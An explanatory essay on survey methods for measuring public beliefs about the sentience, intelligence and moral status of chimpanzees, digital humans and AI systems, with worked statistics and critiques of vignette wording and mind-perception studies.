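# Measuring How Sentient and Intelligent People Think Animals and Digital Humans Are

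## A survey about chimpanzees and digital humans

Psychologists who study how people think about other minds often use rating scales. A respondent reads the name or a short description of a being, then moves an on-screen slider to pick a number from 0 to 100. They might use separate sliders to rate the being's intelligence, its capacity to suffer, and how bad it would be to harm it. The beings can be real, such as chimpanzees, or hypothetical, such as digital humans, which would be computer simulations that copy a human being's body, brain and mental activity in exact detail.

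In July 2024, Carter Allen and Lucius Caviola, two researchers in moral psychology, published a survey of about 400 Americans, who answered the same three questions about chimpanzees and about digital humans. The survey is a convenient example of the method because it is small and simple. It produced only six averages, one for each question about each being, and their order needs some explanation.

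### Sentience, intelligence and moral concern

Here, sentience means the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, pleasure, boredom or warmth. Philosophers also use the word more broadly, for the capacity to have any subjective experience. *Teaching & Learning Guide for: Animal Sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) counts an animal as sentient if there is something it is like to be that animal. The article it accompanies, *Animal sentience*, describes both senses. A creature that saw colours but had no experiences that felt good or bad would be sentient only in the broad sense. It is worth following the convention in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which calls the broad capacity consciousness and the narrow one sentience.

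Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, and it does not always accompany sentience. A newborn baby reasons poorly but plainly feels pain. A chess program beats every human player, but hardly anyone thinks that losing would hurt it. *Animal Sentience: Where are We and Where are We Heading?* quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1789 remark that the morally important question about animals is whether they can suffer, rather than whether they can reason or talk.

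Moral concern is how much a being's interests matter to a given person. Someone who pays extra for eggs from hens with room to move has some moral concern for hens, though probably less than for their neighbours. Psychologists also use the term "moral circle", which *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* defines as the boundary around the entities that receive moral consideration. People tend to include whatever they think can experience the world. But sentience is only one possible ground for concern. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) also mentions autonomy, rationality and dignity, and a person might care about a being on any of these grounds while doubting that it feels anything.

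### Why researchers measure what people believe

A survey is a reasonable way to find out what people believe about chimpanzees, but its sentience ratings don't show what chimpanzees feel. Whether chimpanzees suffer is a question for biologists and philosophers. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings, so, as Browning and Birch explain, researchers infer sentience from a combination of indirect indicators. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift in part of the field from studying which beings are conscious to studying how and why people ascribe consciousness to them. Sentience ratings belong entirely to the second kind of research.

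These beliefs are worth measuring because people act on them. Caviola argues that public beliefs about the sentience of AI systems will affect regulation, consumer demand and decisions about rights, whether or not the beliefs are true. A society that wrongly believed machines were sentient might waste money and effort on their welfare, and might oppose safety measures because they looked like brainwashing. The opposite mistake could be far worse, because there might be billions or trillions of sentient digital beings, and a society that denied their sentience could make them suffer without realizing it.

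The nearest precedent for judging whether machines have feelings is how people judge animals, which they have done for as long as they have kept and eaten them. Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025), in *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, draw on that history to identify psychological, social and economic factors likely to shape beliefs about machines. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, expects that within a decade or two, experts and users will reasonably disagree about whether certain AI systems are sentient or just objects. Society will then have to decide what to do without an agreed answer.

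The Center Square's *Poll: Americans reject legal rights, 'personhood' for AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey in which 77% of registered US voters said that people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. These answers show what voters think the policy should be, but not whether they think AI has a mind. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) is closer to that question. It reports that 68% of Americans agree that non-human entities, such as animals, nature and robots, experience feelings. But someone thinking of a dog and someone thinking of a robot could both agree, so the result doesn't show how many people think robots have feelings. Allen and Caviola avoided that problem by asking about each being separately.

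### The people who answered

Allen and Caviola recruited 400 US participants over two days through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They excluded 3 for incomplete data, leaving 199 women, 194 men and 4 who gave another answer or preferred not to say. The average age was 46.3. The sample matched the US population on age, gender and political orientation.

A sample can match the country on those traits and still differ from it on others. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, tested how much this matters. In late 2024 they gave the same AI questionnaire to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, using the platform's "Representative Sample" option, and to 1,099 Americans from panels that also matched the census on region, education and income. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. The Prolific participants were more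 educated and more liberal, and 64% of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group. They also showed less moral concern for AI and perceived less mind in AI systems, averaging 40.6 on an index of mind perception, compared with 45.6 for the other group. Adjusting for demographic differences would not have closed the gap in moral concern, since they accounted for only about 4% of it.

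So the ratings of digital humans may be a few points lower than a better sample would have given. This is a guess, because the figures from Pauketat and colleagues are for AI in general, and the gap for exact simulations of people could be larger or smaller. A few points would hardly matter, because most of the differences that Allen and Caviola found between the two beings are several times that size.

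The date matters more, because the answers are from 2024 and AI has changed a great deal since then. Caviola warns that attitudes to a technology few people have thought about may be easy to change, and treats early surveys as a baseline for later ones. The six averages are best read as a baseline of this kind.

### The three questions

Each participant rated chimpanzees and digital humans on three sliders. Every question asked for a comparison with a typical biological human, and the labels at both ends of the slider repeated the comparison. In the questions about digital humans, the researchers replaced the reference to chimpanzees with "the digital humans described above". The questions about chimpanzees began as follows:

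| Rating | Opening of the question | Label at 0 | Label at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence rating | "How intelligent do you think chimpanzees are" | "not at all intelligent" | "as intelligent as a typical human" |
| Sentience rating | "How capable of experiencing suffering do you think chimpanzees are" | "not at all capable of experiencing suffering" | "as capable of experiencing suffering as a typical human" |
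| Harm rating | "How bad do you think harming a chimpanzee would be" | "not at all bad" | "as bad as harming a typical human" |

The survey uses the harm rating to measure moral concern. The sentience question covers only part of sentience, because it mentions suffering but not pleasure. All three scales stop at the typical human, so a respondent who thought that a digital human would be more intelligent than that, or that harming a chimpanzee was worse than harming a person, could not record that view on the slider.

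Before rating anything, the participants read that chimpanzees and digital humans have the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as typical humans. After a first round of answers, they talked with an AI model that tried to change their minds about one of the two beings. The figures below come from that first round.

### The first-round answers

Two numbers summarise each set of answers. The mean is the ordinary average, the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The standard deviation describes how far the answers typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, we square each answer's distance from the mean, average the squares, and take the square root. (Statisticians usually divide by one less than the number of people when averaging the squares, which makes almost no difference in a large sample.) Suppose five people answer 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, and another five answer 0,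 20, 50, 80 and 100. Both groups have a mean of 50. In the first group, the squared distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.4. In the second, they are 2,500, 900, 0, 900 and 2,500, which average 1,360, so the standard deviation is about 37, reflecting much wider disagreement.

These are the results, with each standard deviation in brackets after its mean:

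| | Chimpanzees | Digital humans |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence rating | 57.2 (23.8) | 76.6 (24.9) |
| Sentience rating | 87.3 (17.3) | 53.7 (36.5) |
| Harm rating | 83.9 (21.6) | 44.4 (36.1) |

Respondents used sliders to rate chimpanzees and digital humans. On average, they rated digital humans 19.4 points higher than chimpanzees for intelligence, but 33.6 points lower for the capacity to suffer and 39.5 points lower for how bad it would be to harm them.

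Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Everyone rated both beings, but the published chimpanzee means come only from the half of the sample that the researchers then randomly assigned to discuss chimpanzees, and the digital-human means come from the other half, so each mean is based on roughly 200 people. The uncertainty in a mean is about the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For the harm rating of digital humans, that is 36.1 divided by 14.1, or about 2.6 points. The usual margin of error is twice that, around 5 points either way. The same calculation gives a margin of about 3 points for chimpanzees. The difference of 39.5 points is much larger than either margin.

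One standard deviation above the mean sentience rating for chimpanzees would be 104.6, which is off the scale, so the answers must be lopsided, with most people near the top and a thinner tail of lower ratings. The ratings for digital humans had standard deviations of 36.5 and 36.1. If people had spread themselves evenly along the slider, the standard deviation would be about 29, and if half had chosen 0 and half 100, it would be 50, so many respondents must have gone towards one end or the other. Dreksler and colleagues found a similar spread when they asked US adults how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2100. The mean answer was 57.6%, with a standard deviation of 36.5.

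Caviola sums up the main result by saying that participants attributed about half as much sentience to a digital human as to a biological one, and takes this to support the idea that people think biology is necessary for sentience. The summary is fair enough as a statement about the average, but it could be badly wrong about what a typical respondent thinks. A mean of 53.7 with so wide a spread is what one would expect if some people thought an exact simulation would feel everything, others thought it would feel nothing, and relatively few thought it would feel half as much.

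The reversal also doesn't fit well with the "gate effect" proposed by Chiarella and colleagues. They suggest that signs of language and reasoning make people readier to credit a being with feelings, and that people discount other evidence of feeling when those signs are missing. This would predict high suffering ratings for digital humans, since an exact simulation of a person would talk and reason as a person does. Yet participants rated digital humans highly for intelligence but not for capacity to suffer. The chimpanzee ratings are weaker evidence against the gate effect, because people commonly grant feelings to mammals close to humans anyway. The effect may occur only when people have talked to the machine, but a later experiment reported by Caviola found only a small change after such contact. Participants interacted with a version of the language model GPT-4 that described its pain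 at length and begged them to stop whenever they chose to harm it. Their mean rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100.

In these averages, the harm ratings follow the sentience ratings rather than the intelligence ratings, and the researchers' analysis of individual answers shows a similar pattern. But a comparison of only two beings is weak evidence that people care about a being to the extent that they think it can suffer. Chimpanzees and digital humans differ in many ways besides their supposed sentience, since chimpanzees are alive, real, and familiar from zoos and films.

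### What the numbers leave open

The participants had read that digital humans would be able to suffer exactly as humans do. Anyone who accepted this should have set the slider to 100, but the mean was 53.7. Participants who gave lower ratings may have disbelieved the description, skimmed it, or been unable to imagine such a being. The intelligence ratings are similarly puzzling, since a perfect copy of a human brain should be as intelligent as a human, but the mean was 76.6. Perhaps respondents understood "intelligent" differently, or let their doubts about digital humans' feelings affect their intelligence ratings.

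Answers on the slider are also hard to interpret. A person who stops at 50 on the suffering question may mean that a digital human would feel half as much pain as a human, that there is an even chance it would feel as much as a human, or that she has no idea. She might also choose a different number next month, since most people have had perhaps two minutes to form a view of digital humans, compared with years for chimpanzees.

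It is also unclear how well the harm ratings predict what people do outside the survey, where avoiding harm to a being may be expensive or inconvenient. If people do care more about the beings they rate as sentient, they may care because they believe those beings are sentient, or they may attribute feelings to beings they already care about. Checking whether the respondents were right would require a standard. Biologists' indirect evidence can serve as one for chimpanzees, but it is not obvious what could for digital humans.

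## Describing a being that nobody has met

Nobody has met a digital human, so researchers who want people to rate one have to describe it first. They usually do this with a vignette, a short text describing a being or situation for respondents to imagine. Respondents fill the gaps in the text with ideas they already have about people and computers, so their ratings reflect those ideas as well as the researchers' description.

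Small changes to the text can change the ratings a lot. In one experiment in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, participants rated how conscious a humanoid was. Those who read that its inner workings were deterministic, meaning that each state fixed the next, gave a mean rating of 2.54, while those who read a description that emphasised the opposite gave 4.17. Another pair of vignettes varied whether people could predict the humanoid's behaviour and so control it. The means were 3.22 and 3.72, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that their question mentioned conscious decision-making, so some participants may have doubted that a deterministic humanoid makes decisions, rather than that it has experiences. Still, readers who are told that a being is a computer simulation may picture a machine following a fixed program, even if the text never mentions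 one, and rate it as less conscious for that reason.

### The text about digital humans

In a three-sentence vignette, Allen and Caviola asked participants to imagine that advanced computer systems could simulate human beings, "including their bodies, brains, and mental activity in exact detail". They added that these bodies and brains would have exactly the same mechanisms and functionality as biological ones. They began the last sentence with "Therefore" and concluded that digital humans would have exactly the same capacities for suffering, pleasure and other experiences as biological humans.

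A stipulation is a fact that a vignette tells respondents to take as given. The first two sentences contain ordinary stipulations, but the third uses "Therefore" to present the equal capacity to suffer as a conclusion, which readers can dispute. The conclusion follows only if something like functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on its material. A respondent who rejects this view could accept that the simulation is perfect and still deny that it would feel anything. Caviola cites a survey in which only 33% of philosophers endorsed functionalism.

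The researchers asked participants how capable of suffering they "think" digital humans would be, just after giving them the answer. This wording also invited disagreement. Some people will have taken it as a request to repeat what they had read, and others as a request for their own opinion.

Participants read the same claim about chimpanzees, but Allen and Caviola quote only the text about digital humans, so it is unclear how they worded the chimpanzee claim or whether they gave a reason for it. If participants had fully accepted both claims, both means would have been 100. The mean was 87.3 for chimpanzees and 53.7 for digital humans.

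The same amount of careless reading would lower the mean for digital humans far more than the mean for chimpanzees, because people who ignore the text fall back on what they already believed. For chimpanzees, that is probably that they suffer much as humans do. For digital humans, people rely on their beliefs about computers. Subtracting the 12.7 points as ordinary survey noise, from careless reading or a dislike of the ends of the slider, therefore does not leave 33.6 points of doubt about digital humans in particular.

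### Why the answers fell short of 100

Some respondents probably understood the text and rejected its conclusion. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) describes a survey in which participants answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion, including whether a physical basis is necessary for each and whether it is enough. Participants generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul saw consciousness as less physical. Someone who thinks physical parts aren't enough for consciousness can accept that a simulation copies every part of a person and still expect it to feel nothing.

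People who don't believe in a soul might also deny that a digital human could be sentient. *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* hypothesizes that laypeople think of perceptual experience as anchored in the body and close to a person's essence, and that by default they attribute essences only to living things. Even an exact silicon copy of a person would then seem to them to have the wrong kind of body. Caviola adds that people might think a being's origin matters, so that nothing artificial could be sentient even if it were biologically indistinguishable from a human.

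Other respondents may have forgotten or skimmed the stipulation, and the survey data can't show how many did. Most of the participants' messages in the later conversations with the AI model seem to have been about whether chimpanzees or digital humans can suffer, which hints that a good number were paying attention. But the model had been raising the subject itself, so this is weak evidence of what participants had in mind when they first moved the sliders.

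A respondent might also doubt that such a being is possible, and then it is unclear how she should answer. She might refuse by choosing a low number, or instead rate the nearest being she finds possible, such as a computer that imitates people very well. *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* includes an experiment that measured this kind of doubt directly. Participants read about a humanoid that was either conscious or nonconscious and reported whether they found it conceivable. Of the 83 who rated the conscious humanoid, 76 did, compared with 68 of the 94 who rated the nonconscious one. If digital humans are similar, few people will find them inconceivable, although people who can conceive of them may still think that nobody could build one.

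The same experiment shows that people can use a stipulation about consciousness. Participants gave the conscious humanoid a mean rating of 4.98 for free will, and the nonconscious one 2.97. It may have helped that the researchers stipulated consciousness but asked about free will. Allen and Caviola, by contrast, stipulated the capacity to suffer and then asked about that same capacity, which gave participants an obvious opportunity to object.

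Finally, some people may have answered about the computers they know, which people rate very low. Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies whom and what people include in their moral circle, reports that people rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. If everyone had rated digital humans this way, the mean would have been close to zero, so this explains at most part of the result, though possibly a large part. If half the sample had thought of present-day machines and answered 10, and the other half had accepted the stipulation and answered 100, the mean would have been 55, very near the actual 53.7. A mix of people with other reasons for doubt could produce the same figure.

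### Six versions of Emma

Changing a description one piece at a time can show what respondents object to. Ali Ladak and Caviola did this in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports one main experiment and four supplementary ones, with 3,455 participants in total. Caviola described the main experiment in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an episode of PRISM's podcast on machine consciousness. More than 1,000 Americans, recruited as a representative sample, imagined working for a company in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague called Emma on a one-hour video call. Emma is warm, a little shy at first, and talks about her life and dreams. Participants learn only afterwards that she is an AI designed to be indistinguishable from a human in behaviour, appearance and the way she expresses feelings.

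Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, the extent to which Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have real feelings. By Caviola's rough figures, the human scored very close to 100, the chimpanzee a little lower, the ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10.

The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of six versions of the story. Each version kept what came before and added something:

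| Version | What participants imagined | Emma's mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike behaviour | The video call alone | Just above ChatGPT |
| Expert agreement | All experts, from philosophers to AI researchers, agree that Emma has real feelings | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| Emotional bond | They talk to Emma every day for a year and grow very attached to her | Slightly higher, still below the ant |
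| Exact brain copy | Emma is a digital copy of a human brain, with every neuron and synapse simulated one to one | Very slightly below the ant |
| Physical body | Emma also has a robotic body with humanlike skin, hair and movements, and they meet her in person | Level with the ant |
| Gradual replacement | Emma was born human and slowly became an AI | Above the ant, but nearer to it than to the chimpanzee |

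In the last version, Emma is a close friend since childhood who chooses surgery to replace her neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. At each step she confirms that she still feels the same. By the end, she has a chip in place of her brain, but the rest of her body is still biological. Caviola told PRISM that he and Ladak had tried to push the average as high as they could. Since the ant was at about 45 and the chimpanzee below 100, this Emma must have scored between 45 and roughly 70.

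Participants who read the fourth version rated Emma no higher than an ant, even though it described every neuron and synapse and said that all the experts agreed she could feel. The mean of 53.7 in the 2024 survey therefore probably wasn't due to a description too brief to show how exact the copy was. Caviola remarked that a functionalist should give this Emma the same rating as a human. It seems likely that many participants understood the description but didn't believe that Emma would feel anything.

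Participants also resisted the experts' view. They can accept that all the experts in the story agree and still disagree with them. In an earlier version of the study, set in 2200, expert endorsement changed Emma's mean by only about five points, with means of 8.60 and 13.83. (Caviola's text assigns the higher mean to the group told nothing about experts, but he describes the effect as an increase, so he presumably swapped the two.) Most of that earlier study assumed expert agreement, yet 70% of participants attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma.

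The ant is a slightly awkward yardstick. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* calls the levels that people attribute to even the most advanced AI very low, and compares them to an ant's. But the ant's rating of 45 is almost halfway up the slider, much further from total denial than "very low" suggests. The paper calls this low because, as Caviola points out, people spend little time or money on the well-being of individual ants. This is a fair point about how much the answers matter in practice, but 45 is still not a small number, and a reader who saw only the figure for the brain copy might think the public was undecided.

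### Reading a cumulative design

Each version of the story adds an element to the previous one, so comparing neighbouring versions shows that element's effect only in combination with the earlier elements.

Suppose the plain video call produces a mean of 12. Suppose also that expert agreement alone would raise it by 10 points, an exact brain copy alone by 20, and both together by 22, because people who have accepted one reason need the other less. If researchers add expert agreement first, the mean rises from 12 to 22 and then to 34, so the brain copy seems to add 12 points. If they add the brain copy first, the mean rises from 12 to 32 and then to 34, so the copy seems to add 20 points and expert agreement only 2, although the participants haven't changed.

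The interaction could also run the other way. An emotional bond might matter little with a chatbot-like Emma but a great deal with one who has a copied human brain. Ladak and Caviola introduced the bond before the brain copy, so the small rise they found doesn't show what effect the bond would have after it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test every combination of expert agreement, bond, brain copy and body, each either present or absent, which makes 16 versions. With a thousand participants, only about 60 would see each version, but researchers could estimate the average effect of each element by comparing the roughly 500 people who saw it with the 500 who didn't. In the cumulative design, each comparison is between two groups of about 170.

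The cumulative design is still a sensible choice if the main question is whether any combination of these features would bring Emma near a human. The 2025 results show fairly clearly that none of the six did. The design is less suited to ranking the features. This matters most for the gradual replacement, which had the largest effect, because the story changed in several ways at once. Emma now had a human past and a shared childhood, she reported at each step that she felt the same, and her body was biological instead of robotic.

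In the earlier study, one group imagined Emma as a cyborg with a biological body and, in place of a brain, a chip holding an exact digital replica of a human brain. This cyborg is physically very close to Emma after her surgery, but the group rated it only about as high as an ant. The former human's higher ratings may therefore come from her history rather than from what she is now made of. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different stories. Caviola suggested testing more cleanly whether origins matter by describing digital minds that emerge from simulated evolution instead of from an engineer's design.

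### Two exact copies compared

Emma, with her copied brain, and the digital humans of the 2024 survey are all exact simulations of people. Emma was rated a little under 45, and the digital humans were rated 53.7. The figure for the ant is approximate, so the gap could easily be 5 points or 15.

Several differences in study design might have lowered Emma's ratings. Participants first met her as a human and then learned that she was an AI built to be indistinguishable from one, which may have made them feel fooled and suspicious of anything she expressed. Allen and Caviola called their beings "digital humans" from the start, a name that groups them with humans. They also stated equal sentience as a fact, whereas Ladak and Caviola attributed the claim to experts in the story. Participants who rated Emma also rated ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to see her as a better version of it.

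The year-long bond and the expert agreement, both absent from the 2024 vignette, should have had the opposite effect. The questions also differed. The 2024 question covered only suffering, compared with a typical human's. The other question was about real feelings, and in the earlier Emma study it also covered emotions, desires and other mental states, on a scale that went up to "to a great extent". Someone who believes a simulation would have thoughts and desires but no pain could rate it higher on Emma's scale than on the 2024 one.

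The studies differ in so many ways that, with only two averages to compare, any single explanation for the gap would be a guess. Their agreement is more informative, since two quite different descriptions of an exact copy of a human both produced averages near the middle of the slider and well below the chimpanzee's.

Experts see such copies differently. Caviola and Brad Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and Caviola told PRISM that they considered computer simulations more likely than machine-learning systems to be conscious in principle. The median expert gave a 90% chance that conscious computers are possible at all, whereas only about 23% of the public thinks conscious AI is possible in principle. Caviola acknowledges that the experts may not be typical, because people who think machine consciousness is likely have more reason to study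 it. Still, the contrast suggests that a vignette about an exact brain copy gives most readers a much weaker reason to expect feelings than the strong one it gives an expert.

### Imagining a friend and having one

Will Millership, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that imagining Emma is very different from knowing her. He thought that people who had really spent a year growing attached to her might choose differently between squashing an ant and shutting her down.

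Caviola agreed. He said psychologists have long known that people are bad at predicting how they will feel, and that it is even harder with a technology that doesn't exist. He has also suggested that respondents may assume even a very advanced AI would keep some slightly robotic traits, or may not picture it acting on its own initiative. If so, they are rating a less humanlike Emma than the one described.

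The objection applies more strongly to some of the six versions than to others. Readers who are told that Emma's neurons match a human's know as much about her neurons as they would if they had met her, but reading about her can't make them fond of her. The small rise in the emotional-bond version therefore measures how much people expect a bond to sway them, and the effect of a real bond could be far larger.

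He replied that the answers are still useful as a baseline. He also hopes that the relative sizes of the effects will help with extrapolation, since expert agreement, emotional bonds and humanlike bodies could all become real influences. The first point is persuasive, because people can report their present opinion accurately even if they forecast their future opinion poorly. Extrapolating from the effect sizes is riskier, because they depend partly on the order of the additions and because an imagined bond may be a poor substitute for a real one.

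The evidence is mixed on how far opinion would move. The chatbot that begged participants to stop hurting it barely changed their minds, but they only exchanged text with it briefly, and few people would mistake it for Emma. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* expect a large shift. Their median forecast was that 60% of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one exists. Their reasons included emotional attachment, humanlike behaviour and digital minds' ability, which animals lack, to make their case in human language. Only 51 of the 67 experts answered this question, and nobody has a track record in forecasting such things.

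Current opinion also depends on how concrete the question is. Caviola notes that people sound more open to sentient AI when asked generally whether it will ever exist than when asked about a particular AI that researchers describe. The reason isn't known, but the general question may let respondents imagine whatever machine they would find convincing, while a vignette limits them to the one the researchers chose.

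### Checks on what respondents accept

A comprehension check is the simplest addition. After the vignette, the researchers ask what it said about digital humans' capacity to suffer, with the options "less than a typical human", "the same" and "more". This identifies people who skimmed, but it also draws attention to the stipulation, which can cause a demand effect, where respondents change their answers to fit what they think the researchers want. Putting the check after the ratings avoids that, but some people who read the text properly and then forgot it will be counted as inattentive.

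Participants can pass such a check without believing the text, so a designer needs a separate acceptance check. The designer might ask, "When you answered, did you assume that digital humans really could suffer as much as biological humans?" People who say no can then choose a reason, such as that computers can't feel, that nobody could build such a simulation, or that they were thinking of today's AI. These options correspond to the different explanations for the mean of 53.7, and a question like this would have helped a lot to distinguish between them. A comment box can reveal reasons that the researchers didn't think of. Many of Ladak and Caviola's participants mentioned Emma's lack of biological features when they explained their ratings.

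Researchers can also ask participants, before they read the vignette, whether an AI could ever have feelings. In Ladak and Caviola's earlier study, 44% of participants thought this could never happen, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. Someone who answers "never" and then gives a digital human 10 out of 100 probably hasn't misread the vignette.

Researchers can also test the effect of the stipulation by leaving it out for half of the sample. Everyone would read that the simulation is exact, but only one group would read the sentence beginning with "Therefore". If 200 people read each version and the answers vary as widely as they did in 2024, the standard error of the difference between the means is 36.5 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or about 3.7 points. A difference of more than about 7 points would then be unlikely to arise by chance. If the two means were nearly equal, that would suggest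 the sentence had almost no effect on the ratings, and researchers could treat them as people's ordinary opinions about exact simulations.

The right wording depends on what the researchers want to learn. If they want to know whether people think an exact copy would suffer, they should describe its mechanisms without saying whether it suffers. If they want to know how much people would care about a digital human that does suffer, they need to state that it suffers, and they can begin the harm question with "Assuming that this description is true". The sentience rating then becomes a kind of check on whether people accepted the description.

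Excluding everyone who fails the check could bias the results. People who accept that a simulation could suffer probably differ from the rest in their beliefs about souls and bodies, and perhaps in how they treat unfamiliar beings generally. An average based on them alone would represent an unusual part of the public, so it is better to publish it beside the average for the whole sample.

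## Asking about sentience and intelligence separately

In the 2024 survey, respondents rated digital humans as more intelligent than chimpanzees (76.6 versus 57.2) but less sentient, meaning less able to suffer (53.7 versus 87.3). A single score for how much of a mind each being has would have hidden this main result. Averaging the two ratings gives about 72 for chimpanzees and 65 for digital humans, which makes them look much alike. The digital humans' lead on intelligence offsets much of the chimpanzees' lead on sentience.

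Asking about sentience and intelligence separately only helps if respondents distinguish between them. Someone who is fond of chimpanzees might set both sliders high without considering whether an intelligent animal must also be sentient. Psychologists have studied this by asking about many mental capacities and checking which answers correlate. They have found one, two or three underlying dimensions, depending a good deal on how they asked.

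### Two dimensions or three

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, a dog, a frog, a young wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling. Each respondent chose a survey about one capacity, such as feeling pain, and marked on a five-point scale which character in each of the 78 possible pairs was more capable of it. There were 18 of these surveys, each about a different capacity, and six more about personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. Visitors completed 2,399 surveys in all.

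Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each character one score for each capacity. In these data, two capacities correlate if the same characters score high on both. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that account for most of the correlations, and found two. They called one "experience", which covers hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other "agency", which covers self-control, morality, memory and planning. God, for instance, scored high on agency and low on experience.

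They report that experience accounted for 88% of the variance, meaning the differences between the characters' scores, and agency for 8%. But those percentages describe the dimensions before rotation, a step in which researchers turn the axes so that each lies close to one group of capacities. After rotation, each dimension accounts for just under half of the variance. Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists the loadings, which are the correlations between each capacity and the final dimensions. Squaring the 18 loadings for each dimension and adding them up gives about 8.7 for experience and 8.6 for agency, out of a possible 18.

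The 88% is better read as a sign that characters that scored high on one capacity usually scored high on the others. Some researchers conclude that one dimension is enough. *Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference abstract, describes three studies with 40 entities and 270 participants, in which a single dimension explained 82–84% of the variance. This is close to the 88% from 2007, so the disagreement is partly about whether a small second dimension is worth keeping.

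Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, made a different objection. They argued that the comparison task shows how people sort beings, and that it may not show how people divide up mental life. So they asked each participant to rate one being on 40 capacities, from 0 to 6. In their first two studies the being was a beetle or a robot, which they picked because people disagree about both. A third study showed the two side by side, and a fourth used 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. All four studies produced three dimensions:

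| Dimension | Typical capacities | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Hunger, pain, tiredness, fear | 35–40% |
| Heart | Embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong | 26–31% |
| Mind | Remembering, seeing, recognising someone, working toward a goal | 16–20% |

To see why the methods give different answers, suppose some people think beetles feel pain and others don't, but hardly anyone in either group thinks beetles feel pride. Weisman and colleagues could detect this because each of their participants answered about both pain and pride, and the two sets of answers would be nearly unrelated. In the comparison task, a typical respondent judged only one capacity. The averages for pain and for pride both rise from a robot to a dog to an adult human, so the two capacities seem to belong together. When Weisman and colleagues ran the comparison task with their own list of 40 capacities,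 they got experience and agency again, so the task seems to matter more than the list.

However, their method doesn't completely isolate how people connect capacities, because they analysed the beetle and robot ratings together. Some of the pattern must therefore come from the contrast between an animal and a machine. For example, "doing computations" had a strong negative loading on the body dimension in the first three studies, as one would expect if people think that robots compute and beetles get hungry.

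If their three dimensions are roughly right, the slider for suffering covers two of them, the body (which includes pain) and the heart (which includes guilt and depression). A respondent who believes that a digital human could feel humiliated but couldn't have a toothache can't express this by answering a single question about suffering.

### Four ways to ask about sentience

Researchers have used several wordings that look interchangeable but cover different things:

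| Wording | Used for | What it covers | What it leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capable of experiencing suffering" | Chimpanzees and digital humans | Pain and distress | Pleasure, and neutral experiences such as seeing a colour |
| Has "real feelings" | Emma, the AI colleague | Emotions, and perhaps bodily sensations | Neutral experiences |
| "Has conscious experiences" | ChatGPT | Any experience at all | Whether any of it feels good or bad |
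| Is "sentient" | ChatGPT and AI in general | Whatever the respondent takes the word to mean | Everything, unless the survey defines it |

Suffering is the narrowest of these, but leaving out pleasure may not matter much. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked separately about pain and pleasure for 26 entities, and the consistency they report between the two measures implies a correlation of about 0.94. But the entities ranged from plates to people, which would make almost any such correlation high. Opinions about pleasure and pain could still differ for a single unfamiliar being.

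The word "real" in "real feelings" is useful for a being like Emma because it prompts respondents to look past her humanlike behaviour. It may also lower the ratings by suggesting that an AI's feelings might be fake.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have" conscious experiences) to 100 ("clearly has" conscious experiences). The mean was 21.5, and 43% chose 1. The same people's ratings for ten feelings, such as happiness, fear and hope, averaged only 12.3. This gap could arise if some of them thought ChatGPT might be aware of things without enjoying or fearing anything, but the different labels on the scales may also have contributed.

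People also seem to understand "conscious" in different ways. Gray and colleagues defined it for their respondents as having experiences and being aware of things, and it loaded almost equally on experience (0.71) and agency (0.69). Weisman and colleagues gave no definition, and their participants' answers about being conscious grouped mostly with those about hunger, pain and tiredness, perhaps because some participants took the word to mean "awake".

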